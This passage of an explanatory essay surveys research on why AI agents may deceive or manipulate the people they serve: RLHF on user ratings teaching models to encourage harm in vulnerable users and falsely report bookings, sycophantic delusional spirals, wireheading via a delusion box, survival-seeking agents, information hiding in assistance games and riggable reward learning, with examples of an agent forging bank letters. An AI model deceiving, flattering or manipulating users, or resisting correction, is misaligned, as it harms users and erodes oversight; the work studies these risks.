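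Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for a harmful habit or plan, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The researchers set up the simulation so that those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks.
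- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

The ratings in the therapy setting were unrealistic because many real users would prefer good advice. The researchers therefore made only 2 per cent of the simulated users responsive to manipulation, and described those users in the model's input as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving the others appropriate advice.

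An invented example shows why so small a group can matter. Suppose a harmful reply raises a vulnerable user's average rating from 0.4 to 0.9 but lowers everyone else's from 0.8 to 0.2. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, the average ratings are:

- honest with everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.792
- harmful to everyone: 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.214
- harmful only to vulnerable users: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

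The third policy always scores best if the model can recognise vulnerable users, however few there are. When there are fewer, the policy's advantage is smaller and perhaps harder to find in training.

Williams and colleagues tried two countermeasures, the first of which was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. Even when safety data made up as much as 75 per cent of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's results on standard tests for toxicity and flattery, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

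Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried filtering with a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. These methods often helped, but none was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. Users are less likely to discover this deception. They would probably have noticed a false confirmation at some point, but someone who decides not to travel has no reason to check whether the booking tool worked.

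The model sometimes wrote out its reasoning before replying, and it usually justified harmful replies as good for the user. In some cases it also expressed willingness to manipulate the user for the user's own benefit. This reasoning looks like evidence of a plan, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

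These conversations lasted only one or two steps. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. So the experiment supports the claim that ratings can reward deception, but provides little evidence about the effects of a long planning horizon.

### From paid raters to real users

No real people rated the conversations in that study, but people did take part in another study published at about the same time. According to Williams and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF can teach models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. Paid evaluators are harder to exploit individually than users, because a model generally knows nothing about the person who will rate it.

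Later results are less uniform. Abdulhai and colleagues found that instruction tuning had mixed effects, which suggests that this kind of training does not always increase deception. Liang and colleagues, studying hindsight ratings, found that the timing of a rating also matters.

### False beliefs that grow over long conversations

Some chatbot users have become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations, such as that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to study how this could happen when the chatbot's only aim is to agree.

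In each round, the user voices an opinion on a yes-or-no question, choosing each answer with the probability they currently give it. The bot has two pieces of evidence, each pointing to the truth 60 per cent of the time. When it replies impartially, it reports one of them at random. When it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever evidence best supports the opinion the user just voiced, and may invent that evidence. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that every reply is impartial.

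Each reply that supports the false view multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A user who starts at 50 per cent therefore becomes 99 per cent sure once supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by 12. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Hardly any users became 99 per cent sure of the false view with an impartial bot, but half did with a bot that was always sycophantic.

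Forbidding the bot to invent evidence reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. When a user voices the false view, an impartial bot supports it 40 per cent of the time. A truthful bot that chooses the more agreeable of its two facts can support the false view whenever either fact does, which is 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²). While the user keeps voicing the false view, such a bot will on average strengthen it without saying anything false.

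Users do much better if they understand how the bot selects its replies and have to work out only how often it is sycophantic. By Bayes' rule, people who reason perfectly from a correct model are wrong at most about 1 per cent of the time when they are 99 per cent sure, so these users' rate of delusion can't exceed about 1 per cent when averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. The "ideal Bayesians" of the title are therefore at serious risk only if they mistakenly trust the bot to be impartial. Moderate sycophancy still raised informed users' rate of delusion above the rate with an impartial bot, and a small increase could affect many people across a billion users. A truthful but selective bot misled informed users more often than one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to notice.

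Records of real conversations are consistent with this kind of feedback. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat logs from people with delusions. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29 per cent of their messages, and users did so in 15 per cent of theirs. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs better than one without influence from chatbot to user. But this was not an experiment, so something else, such as a worsening illness, could have affected both sides of a conversation. The study also cannot show how common the problem is, because it sampled only people with delusions.

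*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality. The user pasted the message into several other conversations, and the chatbot then claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". The chatbot had written both the message and the claim that it worked, so this was not a real test, though it could seem like a successful one.

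The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About 1 in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief.

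In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, Claude emphatically agreed with what the user already suspected more often than it invented facts, which it rarely did. The problem usually grew as the conversation continued. Some users developed theories of persecution in which every event counted as confirmation. Such a theory protects a false belief, even if nobody designed it to, in the same way as the savings agent's warning that the bank's letters are always unreliable.

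Most users who had adopted a distorted belief showed no regret during the conversation. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't tell whether a friend or doctor later corrected the belief.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for unclear reasons. The ratings are evidence from real users for the incentive that Williams and colleagues simulated, but they do not show that training on ratings caused Claude's behaviour.

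### Has anyone tested control over all the evidence?

None of these studies tests an agent that can take control of everything a person might learn and keep that control over time. The simulations of Chandra and colleagues and the conversations of Abdulhai and colleagues come close in one respect, because the speaker is the listener's only source of information. But the researchers arranged this in advance, so the speaker never has to decide whether taking control is worthwhile, and no independent evidence can expose a lie.

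The forged return label in Zhang and colleagues' work resembles the savings agent's forged bank letters, but it was a single forgery in a short task, and the agent in that task did not control the rest of the user's evidence. The Claude users also had friends, news and other sources that the chatbot did not control.

To test the cost model directly, researchers could give an agent a simulated client, a mailbox and a bank website that it can alter, and train it on the client's satisfaction over many simulated months. By varying the chance that the client checks independently, they could see whether longer horizons first discourage deception and then favour total deception, as that model predicts. They would need more stable training methods than those of Williams and colleagues, whose runs became unstable at ten steps or fewer.

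## Is the incentive gone if the agent's goal concerns the world and not what the person sees?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. A person floating in its tank would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and would not know they were in a tank. Nozick thought people would have good reason to refuse a lifetime in the machine, because they want to write the novel, not just feel as if they had.

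A savings client who is totally deceived is in a small version of this machine. The forged statement gives nothing to a client who wants the money, though it would satisfy one who wanted only the feeling of growing richer.

The thought experiment doesn't settle how much people care about reality. De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave, and many chose to stay. So some of people's reluctance to plug in may be attachment to the life they already have. Still, many people want at least some things to be true, not just seem true, so an agent that serves them needs a goal about the world.

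### An agent that can rewrite what it sees

A designer can give an agent a utility function over observations, U(o), or over states of the world, U(s). If the savings agent's utility is the balance on the latest statement, forging a statement works as well as making a profitable trade. If its utility is the money in the account, forging a statement does not in itself increase it.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines how agents scored on their observations behave when they can fake those observations. An idealised learning agent is given a *delusion box*, which sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program, d, for the box. If the environment produces observation o, the agent receives d(o).

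Suppose the agent's reward lies between 0 and 1 and arrives as part of the observation. The agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Per step, using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P) · 1, because no reward can exceed 1. The agent therefore uses the box once

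P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects 0.6 from honest work switches to the box when it is 71 per cent sure that the box works, and one that expects 0.9 switches at 91 per cent. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can make the agent sure enough.

Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion for an agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations and for one that tries to predict its next observation. The goal-seeker programs the box to show the shortest sequence that counts as success, and the predictor programs it to show something easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations that rule out as many theories of its environment as possible, has no lasting use for the box because it hides what the agent wants to learn. Ring and Orseau argue for these conclusions but do not fully prove them.

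An agent that fakes its own reward may still be harmful. In another version of the model, the environment can change the agent's program. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent then has the same best policy as an agent that wants only to survive. The reward-seeking agent already has the maximum reward, so the remaining threat is that something will alter its program. A client who wanted to replace the agent would pose such a threat.

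If the savings agent's reward is the client's rating, the client is in effect part of the reward sensor. Forging the client's letters then serves the same purpose as programming the delusion box, although the box deceives the agent itself and the letters deceive the client.

### Computing utility from a model of the world

As a remedy, Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, and then compute utility from that model. He uses his own dogs as an example. They are out of sight and he can't hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness, and he judges it by his mental model, not by what he sees at that moment. Watching a film changes his observations a great deal but doesn't change his beliefs about the dogs, because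 he knows the film is make-believe.

Let h be the history of the agent's actions and observations, q the model it has learned, and z a possible history of hidden states in that model. The utility of h is then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z), summed over all z

Suppose the savings agent gets 1 if the account really holds $105,000 and 0 otherwise. After a bad trade, it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the money is there, so its utility is 0.1. If it then forges a letter stating $105,000, the history includes both the letter and the act of forging it. The probability that the money is there stays at 10 per cent, so the utility stays at 0.1. Hibbard requires the model to use actions as well as observations because an agent that looked only at the letter might take its own forgery as evidence that the money is there.

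Hibbard also shows that, under some common assumptions, an agent able to modify its utility function will choose not to. It would judge the change by its current goal, and switching to a goal that forged letters could satisfy would lead to less money in the account.

Hibbard gives two worked examples in which such agents avoid delusion, but acknowledges that he has no proof for a broad class of agents. The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as a person's name, description and photographs, which it later matches to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

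A worse outcome is that the agent matches the specification to the wrong thing. A designer might describe wealth with a thousand examples of bank statements, and the agent might take this to mean the statements themselves. A printed number is as much a part of the state of the world as the money is, so a utility function over states can still reward forgery. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard points out that inaccurate models also cause much simpler failures, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. People would notice many of these quickly, but an agent that understood banking perfectly and valued the statements could go unnoticed for years.

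Dewey took a different approach in 2011. He argued that reinforcement-learning agents would alter their environments to obtain reward whether or not they achieved their designers' goals. His alternative, the *value learner*, starts with a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. It rates an outcome by

Σ P(U | h) · U(h), summed over all utility functions U in the pool

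The forum post *value learners and wireheading* explains why this agent has no reason to wirehead in the traditional sense, by taking control of its own reward signal. The rule P(U | h) specifies which actions and observations can alter the agent's estimate of what is valuable. This rule is an abstract part of the agent's definition, so rewiring a sensor does not change it.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models the observed reward as a function of an inner reward that the agent never sees. The agent's actions can change this function. If the agent rigs its sensor to report 1 whatever the inner reward is, a value learner that understands what it has done should learn nothing from the reading, because the reading is equally likely under every utility function. This protection depends on the learner having the right rule for evidence, since a learner that treats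 every 1 as real approval would draw the wrong conclusion and could have reason to rig the sensor.

### A reason to lie that remains

Even an agent that values the right states can deceive someone as a means to an end. In the earlier example of the drop in March, the fund falls from $100,000 to $92,000 and the agent expects it to recover by summer. Suppose the agent's utility is the true balance in August, and there is a 40 per cent chance that an honest report would make the client sell at the bottom. Honesty then leads to an expected balance of

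0.4 × 92,000 + 0.6 × 100,000 = $96,800

and concealment to $100,000. The agent gains nothing from the false belief as such. It gains $3,200 from what the client does because of it.

The agent would be honest if its utility function also valued the client's wish to know the truth at more than $3,200. That threshold would be different for another client or a larger fall. So the goal has to include what the client wants from the relationship as well as from the account, and the agent has to learn how much each matters to the client.

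### Learning the goal from people who judge by appearances

A learner has to make assumptions about what people believe to infer what they value from what they do. Suppose a learner starts out 90 per cent sure that the client cares about the money in the account (theory W) rather than the number in the report (theory A). The account holds $90,000, the number in the report is $105,000, and the client leaves the money in the fund.

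A client who fits theory A would stay 90 per cent of the time. If the learner wrongly assumes that the client knows the true balance, it expects a client who fits theory W to stay only 20 per cent of the time. Each month the client stays then multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. After three months those odds have risen from 1:9 to about 91:9, and the learner is 91 per cent sure that the client cares only about the report. An agent with that goal would forge statements even though the client would be horrified to find out.

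A learner avoids this error if it knows that the client believes the report. It then expects both kinds of client to stay 90 per cent of the time, so staying is not evidence for either W or A. Suppose the client later visits the bank, sees the true balance and withdraws the money. If a client who fits W would withdraw it at that point 80 per cent of the time, and one who fits A only 10 per cent, the probability of A falls from 10 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

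Discovering a deception penalizes the agent and also gives it evidence of what the person wanted. Total deception removes this evidence, so an agent that has learned to value how things look to the person may go on to prevent the observations that would correct it.

Lang and colleagues showed that even with a correct model of the client's beliefs, several reward functions can fit the same choices, so the model is not always enough to identify what the client wants. Similarly, an honest reporter and one that imitates human conclusions can give identical answers throughout training.

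Some values also never show up in behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of someone who values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had an opportunity to show it, such as by running away from one. An AI system would have to predict this value from limited information. The paper tries to make such predictions possible by extending Bayesian theory of mind, which explains people's actions by their beliefs and values together.

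Not wanting to be totally deceived is a value of this sort. People can't escape a deception they haven't noticed, but they can say in advance what they would want, as Nozick's readers do. However, De Brigard's results suggest their answers depend on how the question is framed.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build the uncertainty about human values into the agent's task. An *assistance game* has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward

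R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. At the start, only the human learns θ, though both know how likely each possible θ is. At every step, both see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did, and receive the reward.

A robot that watches someone every morning can infer that the person wants coffee. In an assistance game, the robot then wants the person to have coffee, rather than copying the person's goal and wanting coffee for itself. The human also has a reason to teach. Someone making coffee alone would take the quickest route, but someone with a robot assistant might show it where the spare beans are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if the robot weren't there is not, in general, the best way for the human to teach it.

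Because the agent shares the human's reward, it has no separate goals that deceiving the human could serve. Suppose the savings fund is failing, and the client will lose 10 by staying and nothing by leaving. A human adviser who earns a fee of 1 for each client who stays would gain 1 from a lie that persuades the client to stay, while an agent that shares the client's reward would lose 10. The agent also gains nothing from the client's approval, which is only evidence about θ.

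In the original game, the robot has little to lie about anyway, because the human sees the whole state and already knows θ. The parameter θ is also fixed, so the robot cannot raise the reward by changing what the human wants.

The guarantee comes from assuming that the agent and the person share the same reward. A real system would consider some set of values for θ, which might not include the true one. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studies a robot that decides when to depart from a person's orders. If the robot's model of preferences omits something the person cares about, it will always have some chance of choosing a worse action, however long it learns. Similarly, if a savings agent's model allows only for clients who care solely about money, the agent would never learn that its client also wants the truth.

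### Assistants that see what people don't

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a perfectly aligned assistant would ever hide information from the person it helps. As in a fully observable assistance game, the human and the assistant share a reward, but here each observes only part of the state.

Emmons and colleagues define hiding by comparing how informative signals are. Signal A is at most as informative as signal B if someone who had only B could produce A from it, using a rule that may involve chance but doesn't depend on the state. For example, a one-line summary of a bank statement is strictly less informative than the full statement, because someone with the statement can write the summary, but nobody can reconstruct the statement from the summary. An action *interferes with observations* if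 the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human a strictly more informative signal.

The first example is encouraging because the best assistant reveals its errors, whereas RLHF can train an agent to hide them. An assistant is about to install CUDA, the package from the example with hidden error messages, on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so the human should not run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average.

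Emmons and colleagues prove a more general result for assistants with no private information, meaning that the human can work out everything the assistant has seen from the human's own observations. Every such game has a best pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes. Emmons and colleagues also identify three reasons why an assistant might interfere in other games.

### Hiding options to point at the right one

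Suppose a person asks for a list of the available CUDA versions. Only some are compatible with the other software on the machine, and only the assistant can see which. The person gets a payoff of 1 for installing a version that works and 0 otherwise. The assistant can't send messages, but it can remove versions from the list.

If only one of the four available versions on the list is compatible, a person who sees the full list picks correctly a quarter of the time, but always picks correctly if the assistant removes the other three. Each removal counts as interference, and Emmons and colleagues prove that every best pair of policies in this game includes some interference. This works even if the person doesn't understand what the assistant is doing and assumes the list is complete.

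This is consistent with the classic result in decision theory that more information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off, because a person who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore offer another definition of interference, which applies to the assistant's whole policy and depends on what someone who knows that policy can learn from the assistant's signals. They prove that at least one optimal pair of policies is always free of interference in this sense.

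The incentive to remove entries also disappears if the assistant can tell the person everything it knows. But messages take time to read, and people sometimes misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to matter even for assistants that can write to their users.

### Faking a choice to learn a preference

The second reason involves something closer to a lie. Suppose a person has to choose one of two computers on a cluster for a job. Some computers are best for work on graphics processors (GPUs) and others for ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs come from either AMD or Intel. The person cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about the brand. The assistant doesn't know these preferences, but later it has to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for the person.

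Sometimes both computers on offer are CPU machines, so the person's choice reveals only their favourite brand. But the assistant can make one look like a GPU machine and see which the person picks.

In the paper's version, getting the preferred brand is worth 1 and getting the right type of machine later is worth 10. If the person is equally likely to have each preference, an honest display yields 1 for the brand and an average of 5 from the assistant's later guess, for a total of 6. The false display yields an average of 0.5 for the brand, because the person can't see it, and then the full 10, for a total of 10.5. So if the person simply picks their favourite, the assistant does best by showing them a machine that doesn't exist.

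The person could make this unnecessary by using the choice as a code, for example by picking the first computer if they prefer GPUs. But the person and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand, and the person would often have to accept the worse brand. If the assistant reads the code backwards, it will choose the wrong type every time and score 0, whereas a guess would have scored 5. Hadfield-Menell found the same danger in a game where a person is still learning which of several options is best. Treating the person's actions purely as messages can produce ideal results, but arbitrarily bad ones if the assistant decodes them wrongly.

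Letting the person and the assistant talk solves the problem better. Emmons and colleagues prove that if each can tell the other everything it knows, at least one best pair of policies involves no interference with the person's observations, and the person can act naturally and take what they see at face value. They acknowledge that an assistant with many decisions to make can't ask about every one.

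The person may also object to the fake choice. The shared reward can depend on the assistant's actions, so it can include a penalty for misleading displays. In this example, a penalty above 10.5 − 6 = 4.5 would make honesty score higher than deception. But the assistant would have to know about the penalty, and it is faking the choice because it doesn't know what the person wants.

### Sparing a person who makes mistakes

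The third reason applies even when neither side has private information. Emmons and colleagues assume the person makes mistakes the way raters do in the usual model of RLHF. The person chooses an option with expected utility u with probability proportional to exp(βu), so a larger β means fewer mistakes.

The person has to run a command with one of two settings. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show them a full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies the right setting but doesn't give its value. After the person reads the summary, the right setting has an expected value of 4.

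With β = 1, the person's average utility is:

- full manual: ½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86
- summary: 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

The summary does better by a little under 2 per cent. A person who knows the right setting is worth only 1 chooses wrongly 27 per cent of the time, but with the summary they think 4 is at stake and choose wrongly about 2 per cent of the time.

In the formula, the person makes mistakes only because they care less when less is at stake, and withholding the stakes makes them more careful. Emmons and colleagues suggest that the manual is harder to read and so easier to misunderstand, which is plausible, but the formula doesn't include length or difficulty. Whether real people behave as the formula assumes is an empirical question.

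The model also doesn't justify hiding more from people just because they make more mistakes. When the person makes more mistakes (β = 0.1), the same calculation gives 2.60 for the manual and 2.39 for the summary, because the person now benefits from knowing when a choice is worth 7. Emmons and colleagues prove that hiding information never helps in a single decision when β is close enough to zero. But for every positive β, they can construct a game in which the best assistant interferes with what the person sees. A communication channel doesn't remove this incentive, because the person has trouble using the information, not getting it.

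They also simulated a shopping game to see how these reasons combine. Each of five products has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees one quality of every product, while the assistant sees the other quality of some products and can hide products from the person. When the assistant had no private information, hiding any product reduced the average result, but hiding became more beneficial as the assistant knew more.

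When an assistant sees two products and the person always picks the visible product with the highest quality they can see, the average result is 1.33 if the assistant hides nothing, 1.35 if it hides the product it considers worst, and 1.21 if it hides all but the one it considers best. By hiding four products, the assistant makes the decision without using what the person knows. This makes sense only if the person would otherwise choose almost at random, which gives an average of 1.

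### Calibrated is not the same as well informed

Emmons and colleagues use the word "interference" instead of "deception" because a person who knows both the rules of the game and the assistant's policy can form *calibrated* beliefs about the world, even if the assistant interferes. A person is calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the things they consider 70 per cent likely turn out to be true.

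The proof treats the assistant as part of the environment. To the person, an assistant that deletes entries from a list is like a screen that fails to show them. A person who knows how the screen fails can use Bayes' rule to work out what the missing entries might have been. The result also holds if the assistant changes its policy between games, provided the person knows the first policy and the rule for changing it.

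But calibrated beliefs can contain very little information. In the computer example, suppose that half the time one of the two is a GPU machine and half the time both are CPU machines, but the assistant always displays one of each. A person who knows this correctly gives every displayed GPU machine a 50 per cent chance of being real. They still know less than they would with an honest display, when they could be certain each time.

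The savings client who knows about the forged letters, and so stays 90 per cent sure of the balance, is in the same position. If nine in ten such accounts hold the reported sum, 90 per cent is the right level of confidence. But the one client in ten whose money is gone is also 90 per cent sure, and has no way to find out that it is gone.

The person also might not be calibrated, even though they can be. In the proof, they track every possible sequence of states. With only ten possible states a month, a year of monthly reports allows for 10¹³ sequences, counting the starting state but not what the assistant might have seen.

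### When the person doesn't know the policy

People rarely know their AI assistant's policy, and nobody can simply read it off the weights of a large language model. Emmons and colleagues note that a person who doesn't know the policy can still form beliefs about the world by assigning a probability to each policy the assistant might have, but those beliefs are calibrated only if the probabilities are.

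Suppose again that the money is there 90 per cent of the time. Honest agents pass on the bank's letters, and dishonest ones always produce a letter confirming the balance. If a share f of agents is dishonest, a client who receives a confirming letter should believe it with probability

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1f)

| Share of dishonest agents | Correct confidence in a confirming letter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
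| 1% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 97.8% |
| 100% | 90% |

If clients assume that 1 per cent of agents are dishonest when the true share is 20 per cent, confirming letters are false about twenty times as often as they expect. Clients may also all be wrong at once. If they all use copies of the same model, either all the agents forge letters or none do. So even if 20 per cent is a reasonable estimate for models in general, every client will be overconfident if this model is dishonest.

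A client who watches for long enough could come to suspect an agent that always reports good news. If results vary independently from month to month, an honest agent should report bad news one month in ten. Two years of unbroken good news are then about 12.5 times as likely from the dishonest agent, and would raise the client's suspicion of dishonesty from 1 per cent to 11 per cent. Five years would raise it to 85 per cent. But a dishonest agent can avoid this by inventing a bad month one time in ten. Its letters would then follow the same pattern as an honest agent's, so the client could learn nothing about the policy from them.

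The definition of interference misses a difference that matters to a client who doesn't know that the letter always confirms the balance. That client will call the bank about a blank page but file the letter away. The letter carries no more information than the blank page, since anyone could produce either without looking at the account, so the two are equivalent for a client who knows the policy.

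An aligned assistant has no selfish reason to lie, even when the person doesn't know its policy. If the reward is shared, the assistant gains only when the person does, and its interference can still help someone who takes everything at face value. The person who sees the shortened CUDA list installs a version that works. But they also come to believe, falsely, that the other versions are unavailable, which could mislead them later when they set up a different machine. The assistant will take that into account only if the later decision is part of the game.

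The person can no longer tell whose interests the interference serves. An assistant that removed the versions a competitor supports would also produce a short, tidy list. It could explain why it removed them, but an explanation helps only if it is true, and a person who can't see the assistant's policy has no independent reason to believe it. They would learn more by comparing some of the assistant's lists with the full ones, at times the assistant can't predict.

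## Can the agent be kept from using its influence over what the person believes and wants?

In an assistance game, the person's preferences never change, so the assistant can only learn them. Real people's preferences do change, partly because of what an assistant tells them. An agent that learns preferences from behaviour may therefore do best by first steering the person towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

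### The window

Suppose an agent shares a room with someone who values a closed window at 2 and an open one at 1. The agent can make one of four suggestions:

| Suggestion | What the person does | How they then value the result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the window shut | Keeps it shut | 2 |
| Open the window | Opens it | 1 |
| Watch a video about mountain climbing | Opens it | 4 |
| Look up the local pollution | Keeps it shut | 3 |

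The video makes the person long for fresh air, and the pollution figures frighten them irrationally. Both effects last. An agent that maximises the person's satisfaction suggests the video, and it needs only a rough estimate of these numbers to do so. The video and the figures lead to opposite results, but the person endorses the result either way, so asking them afterwards would not reveal any manipulation.

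Even a capable agent could recognise the video as manipulative only if it had a theory of how people's behaviour departs from what they really want. If the agent assumes that people always act on their real wishes, nothing counts as manipulation. If it assumes that their behaviour reveals nothing about their wishes, it could open the window against all the evidence. Both theories are wrong, and people don't have an exact set of values that the agent could use to find a better one.

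The forum post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* describes the same problem in an assistance game. The robot's first move can be manipulative, such as using propaganda or drugging the human. The human then pursues one goal if the robot made this move and another if it didn't. The robot could conclude that the human always wanted "the first goal if manipulated, the second if not". It would then seem to be learning the human's wishes while actually picking whichever goal is easier to satisfy.

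A reader of the post replied that if a person can't figure out what they want, we can't expect an AI system to. That excuses an agent for being unsure what the person wants, but not for benefiting from a change it caused.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of this failure. In its model, an agent learns its reward function while acting on it. After a complete history h of actions and observations, the learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each possible reward function R. The agent's actions are part of h, so they can affect what it learns.

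Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities. A learning process is *unriggable* if the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and *riggable* otherwise. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment μ settle the reward function and the agent only finds out which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ

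Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career, so a child who learns to value banking gets 10, and one who learns to value medicine gets 1. What the child knows about the parents determines the type of learning:

- **Uninfluenceable.** The parents always agree, but the child doesn't know on which career. Asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled.
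- **Unriggable but influenceable.** Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is 50 per cent whichever parent the child asks. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career.
- **Riggable.** The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and can choose the career by choosing whom to ask.

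Rigging can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose that in the riggable case, asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 point whichever career is right. Judged as a banker, the child gets 9 points by asking the mother and 10 by asking the father. Judged as a doctor, the child gets 0 and 1. Asking the father is better by both standards. But the child will be judged as a banker after asking the mother and as a doctor after asking the father, so the child compares 9 points with 1 and asks the mother.

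Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss on every reward function the process might learn. They also prove that, for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy accepts such a loss.

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards, so that it gets the point if the other side wins. Whether or not it swaps, there is a 50 per cent chance that the rewarded outcome will be a white victory, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

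An unriggable process need not be uninfluenceable, but it always has the same best policies as some uninfluenceable process, if we allow a large enough set of possible environments. That equivalent process may use strange reward functions. In the child's case, the reward function for a world where both parents say "banker" would have to be 1.5 times success in banking minus 0.5 times success in medicine.

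An agent may also refuse to learn. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a small grid that contained both parents, money representing a career as a banker, and a stethoscope representing a career as a doctor. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. In one version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but it had to treat the two careers as equally likely until it asked. It therefore expected 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 from taking the money and less than 1 from asking, so it took the money without asking. By the standard the parents would have given, it scored −0.1. A savings agent that expects its client to choose a safe, dull investment might similarly put off asking.

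The proposed remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. An agent told to maximise "the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour" can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had it never been switched on, it can still forge a note, but the forgery gives it no information about its goal. On the grid, the default policy was to visit the mother, so the agent treated the answer she would give as correct. When it knew she would say "doctor", it went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

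Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers have to settle much of the process in advance and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely.

Even uninfluenceable learning leaves the savings agent's reason for concealing the March fall, which was to stop the client from selling.

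### Eight answers to the question of whose judgement counts

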